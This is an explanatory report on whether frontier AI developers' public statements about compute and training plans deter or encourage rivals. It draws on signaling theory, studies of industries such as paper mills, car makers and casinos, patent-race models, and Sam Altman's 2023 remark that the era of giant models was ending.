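# Public statements by AI developers about their training plans, and whether they deter competitors

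## How a public statement could change a rival's investment

The companies that develop the most capable AI systems often say in public what they will build next. Executives name the size of a coming model, the number of chips a new data centre will hold, or the sum they expect to spend on both. Sometimes they say they will hold back, as when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, remarked in 2023 that the era of giant models was ending. A competitor that takes such a remark seriously might invest less or more in response, and an executive who foresees either reaction has a reason to choose the words accordingly. The effect may still differ from the intent, since a rival may ignore a remark meant to frighten it off, or change its budget because of one meant only for shareholders.

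### What a training run needs, and how far ahead

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. Developers produce it through a training run, in which many thousands of specialised chips adjust the model over weeks or months using a huge body of text and other data. Developers call the computing power involved compute, and measure it in chips, operations, electrical power or money. They improve their models through better methods and through scaling, which means using more compute, more data or larger models.

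For the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, chips and staff were the two largest costs, at tens of millions of dollars each. Electricity came to only 2–6% of the total. But a small item on the bill can still be slow to arrange, and at the scale of later models power and buildings became the things developers waited for. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, an essay from a research group that measures trends in AI, gives rough waits for each scale of investment:

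| What the developer must obtain | Compute investment | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | about $30 billion | about 2 years |
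| A new leading-edge chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Some builders beat these figures. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, and Quartz (2026) reported that xAI was aiming to bring its second Colossus to one gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear plant, in 12 months. Grid connections, however, have become slower. *How long does it take to power a data center*, an article in the trade magazine Electrical Contractor, puts the wait for power at four years or more, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022, and large transformers alone take two to four years from most manufacturers.

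A developer places many of its orders before it has trained the model they are for, and often before it knows how well its current model will sell. Epoch AI expects investors to manage this uncertainty by committing in steps, perhaps a tenfold increase at a time, and checking the returns before going further. News about a competitor could change their decision at each step.

News of a competitor's training plans matters because the earnings from new capacity depend on who else will have a comparable model when that capacity opens. *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, illustrates this with a thought experiment about capital expenditure (capex), the money companies spend on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. If the world had only one AI company, it would take its time, wait for revenue and redesign its data centres as chips improved,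 even if it were certain that the technology would matter as much as the internet. Sequoia attributes the hurry to competition, arguing that when Microsoft escalates, Amazon has a motive to escalate too, and that both buy land and power early for fear that somebody else will.

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, formally models firms that compete for a few dominant positions and rush to commit early for a head start. Under conservative assumptions, they invest about 50% more than would be efficient. Firms in this race can react to each other's spending without any public statement. But spending becomes visible slowly, over months of construction, and rivals can learn of it much earlier from an announcement.

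### Signals and cheap talk

A signal is an act or statement that lets others infer something the sender knows and they do not. Cheap talk is a statement that costs the speaker nothing directly, whether true or false. A costly signal is one that would not be worth sending if it were false. If an executive tells a conference that next year's model will use ten times the compute, that is close to pure cheap talk, whereas paying a large non-refundable deposit on the chips is a costly signal.

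Cheap talk can carry information. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a job applicant who knows whether her ability is high or low and an employer who does not. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from what she says. The paper adds two tests for statements about plans. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and only then. It is self-committing if the listener's belief gives the speaker a reason to carry out the plan.

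A developer might say it will build the largest cluster in the industry (a cluster is a group of chips wired to work as one machine). The claim may well be self-committing, because if rivals believe it and cut back, the big cluster becomes more profitable and the developer has more reason to build it. It is probably not self-signalling, because a developer planning a modest cluster would also like its rivals to cut back. Rivals should therefore discount the claim, though perhaps not entirely. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) shows that where a market has room for only one firm, talk that has no direct effect on profits can partly settle which firm enters, but cannot settle it completely if the firms' interests conflict even a little.

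Costly signals differ in when the sender bears the cost. In a 2023 brief on AI, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four kinds. Tying hands means making a public commitment that the sender would be penalised for breaking. Sunk costs are paid at the start, such as money spent on a site. Instalment costs are paid later, such as yearly payments under a chip contract. Reducible costs are paid up front, but the sender can earn them back, as with a data centre that pays for itself if its owner uses it.

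Much of what AI companies say about restraint is a form of tied-hands signaling. A public promise binds only if whoever made it would lose more than they gained by breaking it, and that condition can be hard to meet. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this problem for governments. An aggressive state could feign restraint until AI gave it an overwhelming advantage, then break its promise because the advantage would outweigh the damage to its reputation. A state's intentions may also change, as may the people in office. Both problems also apply to a company that promises to wait or to train smaller models, even if it stands to gain a market rather than a shift in the balance of power.

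Statements about buildings become easier to believe over time than statements about models, because competitors can check construction for themselves. Epoch AI dates the construction of large American sites from satellite images, permits and company documents, so competitors would soon learn if a developer had not started building an announced campus. The method is less precise about size, and Epoch AI's estimate of a site's cooling capacity, which it uses to help estimate power, can be off by a factor of two. Satellite images also don't reveal a plan for a training run or a decision not to start one.

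### What it takes for words to deter

Deterrence here means that a rival invests less, later or not at all because of a public statement, and matching means that it responds by investing more or sooner. Pre-emption means committing to capacity or buying scarce inputs first, so that a rival's investment earns less. Pre-emption needs real purchases, but a developer can use a statement to advertise or exaggerate them.

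For words to deter, all of the following must hold:

1. The rival hears the claim.
2. The rival believes it.
3. The rival expects a lower return on its own investment because of it.
4. The rival can still change course.

Suppose a rival is considering a training run that costs $3 billion and has a 40% chance of winning a prize worth $10 billion. Its expected gain is 0.4 × $10 billion − $3 billion = $1 billion, so it invests. Then a competitor announces a much larger run. The rival believes the announcement and lowers its estimate of its own chance to 20%. Its expected gain falls to 0.2 × $10 billion − $3 billion = −$1 billion, so it does not invest.

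But the announcement may also raise the rival's estimate of the prize. If a well-informed competitor is willing to spend that much, perhaps the market is bigger than it looked. If the rival now values the prize at 20, its expected gain is 0.2 × 20 − 3 = +1 again, and it invests. A third company that had stayed out because it valued the prize at only 7 (0.4 × 7 − 3 = −0.2) would make the same revised calculation and invest too. The announcement then leads to matching, though it would have deterred the rival if the rival's estimate had not changed.

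The same figures show how much belief and timing matter. Suppose the rival thinks the announcement is true with probability *q*, and its chance of winning stays at 40% if the announcement is false. With the prize still at 10, its expected gain is 1 − 2*q*, so the announcement deters it only if *q* is above one half. If the rival instead believes the announcement fully but has already spent 2 of the 3 and can't recover it, only the remaining 1 counts. Its expected gain from finishing is then 0.2 × 10 − 1 = +1, so it continues the run. Developers order chips and power early, so many announcements must reach rivals in this position.

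Economists who model research races also find that an announcement can either encourage or deter a rival's investment. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a laboratory whose warning about a dangerous capability also hints at its progress. A competitor can keep its planned pace or speed up, and its gain from speeding up is the commercial value of moving early minus the direct cost and the added risk. News of the leader's progress raises that value and encourages pursuit if the leader's advantage is still contestable, but discourages pursuit if the advantage is insurmountable. Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, model a firm that announces a pending patent. The announcement deters a follower's research unless it makes the follower too optimistic about its own prospects, which happens when the two firms'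 projects are closely related. Kocourek, in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, finds that a firm has an incentive to reveal a breakthrough only if its rival has not revealed one and research is costly.

It is not obvious whether a public statement would deter or encourage a rival's investment in frontier AI. The research is extremely expensive, which makes deterrence more likely. But the leading developers train broadly similar models by broadly similar methods, so one company's success is good evidence that the others could succeed too. This similarity seems to matter more than the expense as long as no lead looks permanent.

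*Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) reports an experiment on whether people respond to costless threats. Each defender faced eight potential entrants in turn. One defender in three was a type that preferred to fight, and entrants did not know which type they faced. In theory, a private, costless threat should make no difference, because every defender has the same reason to send one. Yet in the first round, 83% of potential entrants entered when defenders could not communicate, and only 38% did after a threat. By the third round the effect had disappeared, because entrants could by then see how the defender had treated earlier entrants. In later rounds, threats were associated with slightly more entry.

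The subjects in Tingley and Walter's experiment were students, and all of them played the version without messages first, so practice may explain part of the difference between the two versions. *The Value of Cheap-talk and Costly Signals in Coordinating Market Entry Decisions*, however, found that neither cheap talk nor costly signals had much effect on how well players coordinated. AI developers resemble Tingley and Walter's later entrants more than their early ones, because they have watched each other for years and know whose announcements came true. If public statements do deter competitors in this industry, the effect would probably appear where the speaker or the technology is new.

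### Who else is listening

A statement about training plans has several audiences besides competitors. Investors want to hear that the company expects enough demand to justify their investment. Recruits prefer to work where there is plenty of compute. Suppliers such as chipmakers and power utilities expand only if they believe the orders will come, and they are not always convinced. When Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief, according to Epoch AI. Customers prefer to build products on models from a company they expect to still be near the front in three years. Governments grant permits, contracts and sometimes subsidies, and they may base rules on how powerful they expect the next models to be.

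A public statement about training plans can reach investors, suppliers and rivals at once, which makes its intent hard to judge. An executive raising money for a data centre would say nearly the same thing as one trying to scare off a competitor, and one person may want both results from one sentence. The same difficulty arises with patents. Angenendt and Ganglmair list other researchers' explanations for publicising a pending patent: attracting start-up funding, showing consumers that an invention is good, building a reputation, and bargaining over licences. CSET also cautions that not all signals are intentional. Having several audiences limits exaggeration somewhat, because a company that inflates its plans to worry a rival also misleads its own investors and suppliers.

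### Evidence of intent

Internal documents are the best evidence of what a speaker wanted a public statement to achieve. An email in which executives discuss how a competitor will react to an upcoming announcement nearly settles the question. Such documents rarely become public except through lawsuits and leaks, so their absence is little evidence that the speaker didn't intend to influence competitors.

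A gap between private and public statements is weaker evidence of an attempt to mislead competitors, but it is easier to find. If an executive tells the public that the era of large models is over while telling suppliers to prepare for a larger one, the executive wants somebody to believe something false. That may be a competitor, a regulator or the press.

A speaker who would lose a great deal if a claim turned out to be false probably believed it, but a claim that puts nothing at risk is an easy way to mislead and deserves suspicion. Even a sincere claim can be meant to deter, since a company that really has bought the chips may be very keen for its rivals to know.

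### Evidence of effect

Evidence of an effect has to start with a dated change of plan, and the date has to fit the lead times. A company that announces a two-year construction project a week after a competitor's speech almost certainly chose the site before the speech. Companies can redirect research staff faster. Ding cites OpenAI's own report that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This case is unusual in having both a date and the company's own explanation. But OpenAI was responding to a rumour, not a public statement, and it shifted research effort, which is a much smaller commitment than a construction budget.

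A rival's own explanation for its spending may also be unreliable, because it is meant for an audience. Blaming competition gives a chief executive a convenient way to justify higher spending to shareholders. A chief executive who claims to ignore competitors may be telling the truth, or may be too proud to admit their influence.

The hardest thing to establish is what the rival would have done anyway. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives OpenAI's disclosed compute as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. A company growing at that rate will announce a record expansion after almost any public statement, whether or not the statement influenced it. An outsider can learn far more from a departure from that trend, such as a cancelled site or an order brought forward.

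Companies may also make similar changes at the same time because of a common cause, such as rising demand, cheaper credit, a new generation of chips or a widely read research result. This can look like one company responding to another. Tingley and Walter note two further problems with historical records: it is hard to account for what listeners believed beforehand, and talk tends to accompany costly acts, so nobody can tell which of them had the effect. Ding accepts that public records therefore cannot establish whether an announcement Anthropic made in 2026 altered the release schedule of its competitor OpenAI.

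Economists can separate the effect of news about competitors from common causes by choosing at random who receives it. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) did this with Italian firms in *The Innovation Race*. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark*, they asked roughly 3,000 firms what share of their competitors used AI or robotics, then gave a random half of them the true figures. The firms had guessed about 25 percentage points too low. For each extra percentage point of competitors that a firm expected to adopt advanced technologies, its own planned adoption of robotics rose by 0.704 points. The study found no significant effect for AI, though it could not rule out a modest one. *Innovation without Borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design and found an effect for AI of 0.570 points for each extra point of expected investment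 by similar firms in the same country. It found no significant effect for expected investment by firms abroad.

Both studies found matching and no sign of deterrence. But they concern firms that use AI, and these firms were learning what their competitors did, with no reason to suspect a boast. The Italian study also measured intentions, and UCLA Anderson Review points out that the researchers did not follow up to see whether firms carried out their plans. There are far too few frontier developers for an experiment of this kind, so researchers have to compare what a rival does after a statement with the plans, orders and budgets it already had in place that day.

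## When firms in other industries announced their plans

Economists have measured how rivals reacted to announced plans in older industries, which have long records of the plans that firms carried out, revised or dropped. Announcements deterred rivals in some markets and encouraged them in others. The effect probably depended mostly on whether rivals learned something about the announcing firm or about the market they all shared.

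### Paper mills

An announced paper mill is a fairly close parallel to an announced data centre, because both are large, expensive and slow to build, and the firm can still cancel them. In *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry*, Christensen and Caves (1997) estimated what made firms in eleven North American pulp and paper industries more likely to abandon capacity expansions they had announced. They used a logit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. The model accounts for market growth and for how fully existing mills were running, so a slump that hurt every firm should not be mistaken for a reaction to rivals.

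Firms were more likely to abandon a project if rivals announced unexpected projects in the following year. In the supplement to their paper, Christensen and Caves estimated a coefficient of about 0.22 for each such project, which raises the odds of abandonment by about a quarter. If a firm had a 10% chance of abandoning its mill, one unexpected rival project would raise that to about 12%. When they counted only projects in the same region, the coefficient rose to 0.49, which would raise the same firm's chance to about 15%.

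This average combines opposite effects in different industries. Unexpected announcements made firms more likely to abandon their projects only in the less concentrated industries, where many producers shared the market. In more concentrated industries, they made firms more likely to finish. Perhaps a firm with only a few large competitors is more afraid of losing its position to one of them, while a firm with many competitors sees a new mill mainly as a sign that there will soon be too much paper.

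The supplement also shows which announcements rivals had more reason to believe. The odds of abandonment were roughly 30 times as high for projects with no date attached as for otherwise similar projects with one. Firms with small market shares announced a disproportionate number of projects and abandoned more of them. Christensen and Caves tried six measures of a firm's record of finishing what it announced, and none significantly predicted whether it would finish the next project.

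The study has two weaknesses as evidence of deterrence. A firm may announce a mill because it has heard that a competitor's project is in trouble, which would produce the same correlation with cause and effect reversed. The sample also includes only announced projects, so it misses any firm that heard about a competitor's mill and never proposed one of its own.

### Car makers' production plans

American car makers announced plans far more often, and their rivals responded by matching them. *Information Sharing and Competition in the Motor Vehicle Industry* (Doyle and Snyder, 1999) uses nearly 7,000 production plans that General Motors (GM), Ford, Chrysler and American Motors gave to a trade journal between 1965 and 1995. The journal printed each firm's planned output for a given month up to six months ahead, followed by revisions until the month was over. It published all the firms' figures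 in the same issue, so no firm saw a competitor's new plan before submitting its own.

Doyle and Snyder estimated how each firm's second plan for a month depended on its rivals' first plans, allowing for its own first plan and the time of year. When Ford's first plan was 1,000 cars higher, GM's second plan was 196 cars higher. Since Ford was about half GM's size, a 10% larger plan at Ford was associated with a roughly 1% larger one at GM. Ford's plans responded to GM's and Chrysler's in the same direction. Ford also built 86 more cars when GM's plan a month ahead was 1,000 cars higher.

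The firms were free to depart from their plans. Planned output exceeded actual output by about 6% on average, and by nearly 9% when the firm made the plan 40 or more days ahead. But the plans still predicted output well, so rivals had reason to take them seriously.

Doyle and Snyder offer two readings of a large production plan to explain why rivals matched. It might mean that the firm's own costs have fallen, in which case rivals should expect a stronger competitor and produce less. Or it might mean that the firm expects demand for cars to rise across the whole market, in which case rivals should raise their own forecasts and produce more. The car makers behaved as if they were learning about demand.

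The researchers used strikes to check this explanation, because a strike at Ford lowers Ford's output but is little evidence about demand for cars. GM cut back after a low Ford plan, but if a strike reduced Ford's output by 100,000 cars in a month, GM built about 33,000 more. The firms therefore moved in the same direction after news about the market and in opposite directions after news about one firm.

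Doyle and Snyder conclude that it would be "futile" for a car maker to exaggerate its plans in the hope that rivals would cut back, because the rivals would build more. They can't rule out collusion, since firms jointly maximising their profits would also have raised output together. The firms might also have all received the same news, with some slower to act on it. Doyle and Snyder reply that the responses ran both ways between GM and Ford and between Ford and Chrysler, which would be odd if one firm were just slow. A greater limitation for this report is that these were monthly decisions about existing factories. A firm can reverse such a decision in weeks, so matching a rival's increase is much cheaper than it would be if it required a new plant.

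### Why built capacity is different

Dixit (1980), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, explained why a finished plant can keep a competitor out when a threat to build one can't. The argument depends on what the established firm would want to do after the competitor entered. Suppose the market price is 100 minus the total output of both firms. Each unit of output requires capacity that costs 30, and costs another 10 to produce. A newcomer must also pay 200 to set up.

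- **The established firm has only announced a large plant.** When the newcomer arrives, both firms face the full cost of 40 for every unit. Each does best by producing 20, so the price is 100 − 40 = 60. The newcomer earns 20 × (60 − 40) = 400, which more than covers the 200, and it enters.
- **The established firm has already built capacity for 40 units.** It has spent the 30 per unit whatever happens next, so only the running cost of 10 affects its decision. It now does best by producing 40, and the newcomer by producing 10. The price is 50, and the newcomer earns only 10 × (50 − 40) = 100. That does not cover the 200, so it stays out.

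In the first case, the established firm could still have threatened to produce 40 units, but the newcomer would have had no reason to believe it. If the newcomer made 10 units, the firm, at a full cost of 40, would earn 400 by producing 40 units but 625 by producing only 25. The threat becomes credible once the firm has sunk the cost of its plant. An announcement can help only if the newcomer learns from it about a plant that exists, or one that the firm can no longer profitably cancel.

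In the early 1970s, DuPont held 40% of the North American market for titanium dioxide, a white pigment. It began building a plant twice the normal size, and seems to have done so to pre-empt its rivals' expansion. But in *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, Lieberman (1987) studied 38 chemical products, using statistical models of investment and individual case histories, and found that established firms rarely built excess capacity to keep others out. Newcomers and established firms invested in much the same way.

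That finding is weaker evidence against Dixit than it looks. In the example, the established firm would use all 40 units of its capacity even if nobody tried to enter, so someone looking for idle plants would miss the deterrence. A better test is whether rivals hold back after a firm invests, and there is some evidence that they do. Gilbert and Lieberman (1987), in *Investment and Coordination in Oligopolistic Industries*, studied 24 chemical products and found that one firm's investment made its rivals temporarily less likely to expand. Large firms tended to keep their market shares over time, while smaller firms tended to invest at the same time as their rivals. Gilbert and Lieberman conclude that investing first mainly lowered the risk of building unneeded capacity. It brought no lasting gain in market share, and the firms apparently took turns investing.

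Established firms' responses also depended on who was investing. Lieberman's *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (1987) covers 39 products. In the concentrated industries, established firms invested more after a newcomer entered but less when another established firm expanded. The less concentrated industries showed no such difference. All three chemical studies measure investment, not announcements, so they can show only the most that a believed announcement might achieve. For these products, that would probably have been a delay.

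Deterrence is hard to detect because a market where a threat kept competitors out looks the same as one that nobody wanted to enter. Cookson's *Anticipated Entry and Entry Deterrence* (2017) partly avoids this problem by using data on plans to open casinos in the United States, including plans that failed. Established casinos expanded when somebody planned a casino nearby, but only if it was uncertain whether the new casino would open, as one would expect if they were trying to prevent it. An average expansion of 2,300 square feet was associated with a 6.8-percentage-point higher probability that the planned casino would never open.

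The newcomers' plans thus prompted existing casinos to expand, and this expansion deterred the newcomers. Not every casino could respond, though. Cookson (2017), in *Leverage and strategic preemption*, found that casinos with little debt expanded by 30% when they faced an entry plan, while those with heavy debt did not expand. The estimates are still associations, and a plan may fail for reasons that also encourage the existing casino to grow. Cookson adds that deterrence works best where newcomers also face other serious barriers.

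### Products that did not exist yet

Software companies have often announced products long before they could sell them, and critics call the emptiest of these announcements vaporware. Haan (2003), in *Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence*, models an established firm that knows whether it can release a new product and a potential entrant that doesn't know whether the firm can. In equilibrium, the firm can gain by announcing a product that does not exist, even though the entrant understands the firm's incentive to lie. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* adds uncertainty about demand for the product. Each firm has a private estimate of the market, and an announcement may affect a rival's willingness to develop the same product.

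It is harder to show that companies do this on purpose. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) examined 123 important software products that companies announced before launch between 1985 and 1995, and found that 47% arrived more than three months late. But lateness is poor evidence of a bluff, because software is often late. In a 1995 survey of 8,000 software projects by the Standish Group, a consultancy, 84% missed their deadline, exceeded their budget or lacked promised features. Delays are also expensive for the company. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 firms that missed a launch date and found that admitting it reduced their market value by 5.25% on average.

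The best-known dispute over such an announcement was between IBM and Control Data, a much smaller computer maker. In 1963, Control Data announced the 6600, which was faster than any computer IBM sold. Thomas Watson Jr., who ran IBM, wrote to his colleagues asking how IBM had lost its lead to a laboratory of 34 people. In 1964, IBM announced a rival machine at the top of its new System/360 range, but did not deliver one until 1967. Control Data complained that customers had put off buying the 6600 to wait for IBM's machine, and sued in 1968. The companies settled in 1973, so no court ruled on what IBM had intended.

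Control Data kept investing and later brought out an even faster computer. If IBM's announcement hurt Control Data, it did so by leading customers to wait. An announcement can do that kind of harm only if buyers can postpone their purchase and are then tied to what they bought. The episode is also a clear case of matching, since IBM acted in response to Control Data's own announcement.

### Revealing a breakthrough in a patent race

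A firm that has made real progress can announce that progress instead of a plan. Kocourek models this choice for two firms competing for a patent worth *v*, which goes to the first firm to make two breakthroughs. At every moment, each firm chooses its research effort *e*, which is its chance per unit of time of making the next breakthrough. The effort costs ½α*e*² per unit of time, where α sets how expensive research is, so doubling the effort quadruples the cost. Firms discount future money at rate *r*.

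It helps to start with the case where everyone can see everyone's progress. With α and *v* both set to 1 and *r* to 0.1, Kocourek's equations give the following efforts:

| | Rival has no breakthrough | Rival has one breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm has no breakthrough** | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| **Firm has one breakthrough** | 0.47 | 0.70 |

When a firm learns that its rival has made the first of the two breakthroughs needed to finish, it tries less hard if it has made none, because it would have to make two before the rival makes one more. If it has already made one itself, it tries much harder, because either firm could finish with its next breakthrough.

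In the main version of the model, each firm sees only its own progress and has to guess its rival's. As time passes without a patent, each firm thinks it more likely that the other has made its first breakthrough. This probability never reaches 1, because a rival that had made its first breakthrough long ago would probably have finished by now. A firm with no breakthrough gradually becomes discouraged and reduces its effort. Once it makes one, its effort jumps and then keeps rising.

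Kocourek then lets a firm prove its first breakthrough whenever it likes, without giving away any technology. Its decision can be worked out backwards:

1. Suppose the rival has already revealed a breakthrough. The firm then keeps its own secret, because the rival is only one step from the patent and would work harder if it knew the race was level.
2. Suppose the rival has revealed nothing. Revealing then has one benefit, which is that a rival without a breakthrough will reduce its effort.
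3. Revealing also has two costs. A rival that has a breakthrough, or makes one later, will work harder than it otherwise would. And by the reasoning in step 1 that rival will now stay silent for good, so the firm that revealed will know less about its competitor than its competitor knows about it.
4. The benefit outweighs the costs only if the rival is likely to go without a breakthrough for a long time. That is the case when research is difficult.

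The difficulty of research here is measured by α*r*/*v*. Solving the equations numerically, Kocourek finds that firms never reveal if difficulty is below about 0.111 and reveal at once if it is above about 0.171. In between, a firm reveals with a probability that falls to zero over time. The efforts in the table are for a race with a difficulty of 0.1, so those firms would never reveal.

These thresholds are easier to interpret in terms of what the research project would be worth to a monopolist starting from nothing. Firms reveal their progress at once if that value is less than 26.3% of the patent's, and never if it is more than 34.8%. Firms therefore benefit from announcing progress only if the costs and delay of research would consume most of the patent's value.

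Because *v* is in the denominator, a more valuable prize makes firms more secretive. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) similarly finds, in a different model, that very strong rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing intermediate discoveries. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) explains why a leader might disclose even when this helps its rival. The disclosure signals commitment to the project and may persuade the rival to leave.

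Kocourek's result holds for several other cost functions, and a firm that starts with an advantage is more willing to reveal. But the result depends on two strong assumptions: that a firm can prove its claim, and that its rival learns nothing useful from the proof. Kocourek notes that in practice a revelation may also attract investment, leak technology, or show rivals that a problem can be solved, and leaves all three effects out of the model.

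### Showing a lead and showing that something can be done

The last of these omissions could reverse the result. When a firm reaches a milestone, its rivals usually learn both that the firm is ahead, which discourages them, and that the goal is achievable, which encourages them.

An early demonstration of a doubted method is likely to attract competitors, while another success with a proven method is more likely to discourage them. A rival's overall chance of winning is its estimate of the probability that the approach works at all, multiplied by its chance of winning if it does. Suppose a firm shows an early result from an approach that most people doubted. The rival raises its estimate that the approach works from 0.4 to 0.9 and, seeing that it is behind, lowers its chance of winning if it does from 0.5 to 0.3. Its overall chance rises from 0.20 to 0.27, so it has more reason to invest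 than before. If the approach is already well established, the first estimate can rise only from 0.9 to 1, and the same drop from 0.5 to 0.3 in the second reduces the rival's overall chance from 0.45 to 0.30.

Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, draws on models of two-stage races to argue that news of a competitor's interim success in drug trials could deter or encourage a firm, depending on how strong the competitor's research is.

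Rivals have still more reason to continue if a firm shows how it got its result. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) compares phases of competitions in which entrants could see the best solution so far with phases in which they could not. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many new records over the same interval. This evidence concerns published solutions, and a bare claim of success would presumably help rivals much less.

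### What carries over to AI developers

Several conditions that favoured matching in these industries also hold for frontier AI. Few companies train the most capable models, as in the concentrated paper industries where rivals' announcements encouraged firms to finish their mills. Nobody knows how large the market will be, and a developer that announces an enormous data centre reveals something about its forecast of demand. Rivals may take the announcement as evidence of strong demand, as GM did with a large production plan from Ford. Developers also use similar methods, which favours matching too.

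An announcement could deter competitors the way an oil or mineral strike encourages them only if its news applied to one company alone. An exclusive contract for scarce chips or power comes close, because it strengthens the announcing company and leaves less for everyone else. A forecast that larger models will be far more capable is the opposite kind of news, since it applies to any company that can afford one.

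Dixit's argument applies only partly to data centres. Like chemical plants, they are expensive and slow to build, but their owners can rent them to other companies or run other kinds of work on them. A pigment plant makes pigment or stands idle, so its owner keeps producing when a rival enters. If a data centre's owner could recover the whole cost through other uses, every chip it used for its own models would mean giving up rent, and the capacity would not commit it to competing. Chips also lose value as better ones appear, so any deterrent effect may fade even sooner than the temporary one that Gilbert and Lieberman found in chemicals.

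AI developers' announcements are also harder to compare than those in the older studies. The car makers reported the same quantity to the same journal every month, and rivals could soon check it against actual output. AI developers choose when to announce plans and whether to state them in chips, gigawatts or dollars, and they may give no completion date. Evidence from the paper industry suggests that rivals should give little weight to a plan without a date.

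Kocourek assumes that firms can prove what they reveal. This fits a finished AI model, which others can test, much better than a plan to train one. The patent, the single prize in Kocourek's race, fits AI less well. Developers release one model after another, and a company that loses one round can sell the next, so news of a competitor's lead should discourage it less. The prize in AI may also be extremely large, which in Kocourek's model is a reason for firms to stay silent. Developers announce a great deal anyway, which suggests that they are often speaking to investors, customers or recruits, whom Kocourek's model leaves out.

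The casino studies are especially relevant to newcomers. A start-up that announces a plan to build a frontier model gives established developers time to respond, and those with plenty of cash and little debt are best able to. The start-up may have to announce its plan anyway, because it cannot raise the money in secret.

Finally, none of the older industries had a reason to hold back together. A paper company that builds too many mills loses money, whereas some AI developers believe that going too fast could cause a disaster for everyone. Two papers try to deal with this difference. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding models a warning that also hints at progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can either race or keep to a safer pace, where each firm notices only after a delay that the other has started racing. By then the firm that raced first has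 a lasting lead, so the threat of a response restrains it less. The model implies that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before they release a product. Doing so assures a rival that it has no need to speed up, whereas a firm in the patent race reveals its progress to make a rival give up.

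## OpenAI says in 2023 that the era of giant models is ending

On 13 April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, Sam Altman spoke by video link at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He predicted that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would make its models better in other ways. He also denied that the company was training GPT-5, GPT-4's expected successor. A competitor that believed him might have cut back its own plans or seen a chance to catch up.

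Altman made the forecast while discussing how to judge a model. He thought people paid too much attention to parameter count, the number of adjustable values inside a model, and compared this to the chip industry's old race for higher clock speeds. According to The Decoder, he said that today's smartphone chips are far more powerful than those early processors, and hardly anyone cares about their clock speed. He would be glad to improve OpenAI's models with fewer parameters, or by combining several smaller models, but VentureBeat quotes him as saying that parameter count might still "trend up".

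Altman made the denial when he was asked about the open letter of March 2023, which called on AI developers to pause for six months. An early version of the letter had stated that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," Altman said. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reports that he told a US Senate hearing on 16 May that OpenAI had no plans to start training the model within six months, and told an audience in India in June that the company was "nowhere close to it". In February, analysts at Morgan Stanley had inferred from Nvidia's chip sales that OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.

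### Smaller models can need more compute

It would have been easy to hear the forecast as a statement that developers would soon need less compute. VentureBeat wrote that the era of unlimited data, computing and model size was drawing to a close. But parameter count is only one of the things that determine how much compute a training run needs. A standard approximation is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, and *C* is the number of arithmetic operations. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If its next model has half as many parameters but four times as much text, training takes 2.4 × 10²⁵. The model is half the size and needs twice the compute, so a rival that ordered fewer chips because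 models were getting smaller would have made a mistake.

Developers had good reason to make this trade, because a smaller model costs less every time a customer uses it. Mustafa Suleyman, who ran a rival developer called Inflection AI, pointed out that summer that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and that three years later developers were getting similar capabilities from 2 billion or fewer. He said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that the cost of using such a model had fallen a lot, but the compute needed to train it had not fallen hugely.

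Altman's forecast about parameters held up well for at least a year. Epoch AI estimated from prices and speeds that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, though the estimate could be off by a factor of two. The Decoder lists several reasons why models shrank, including longer training on more text and distillation, in which a large model helps to train a smaller one. Because distillation requires a large model, a company that sells small models may still need a giant one to train them.

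### Why Altman might have said it

Aidan Gomez, whose company Cohere competed with OpenAI, took the forecast as a sincere technical judgement. He told VentureBeat that developers might have made their models larger than necessary. His view is some evidence that the forecast was sincere, because a competitor has no obvious reason to defend OpenAI, although the head of a smaller company may also have been glad to hear that size mattered less. The cost of training also suggests that the forecast was sincere. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, notes that GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million to train.

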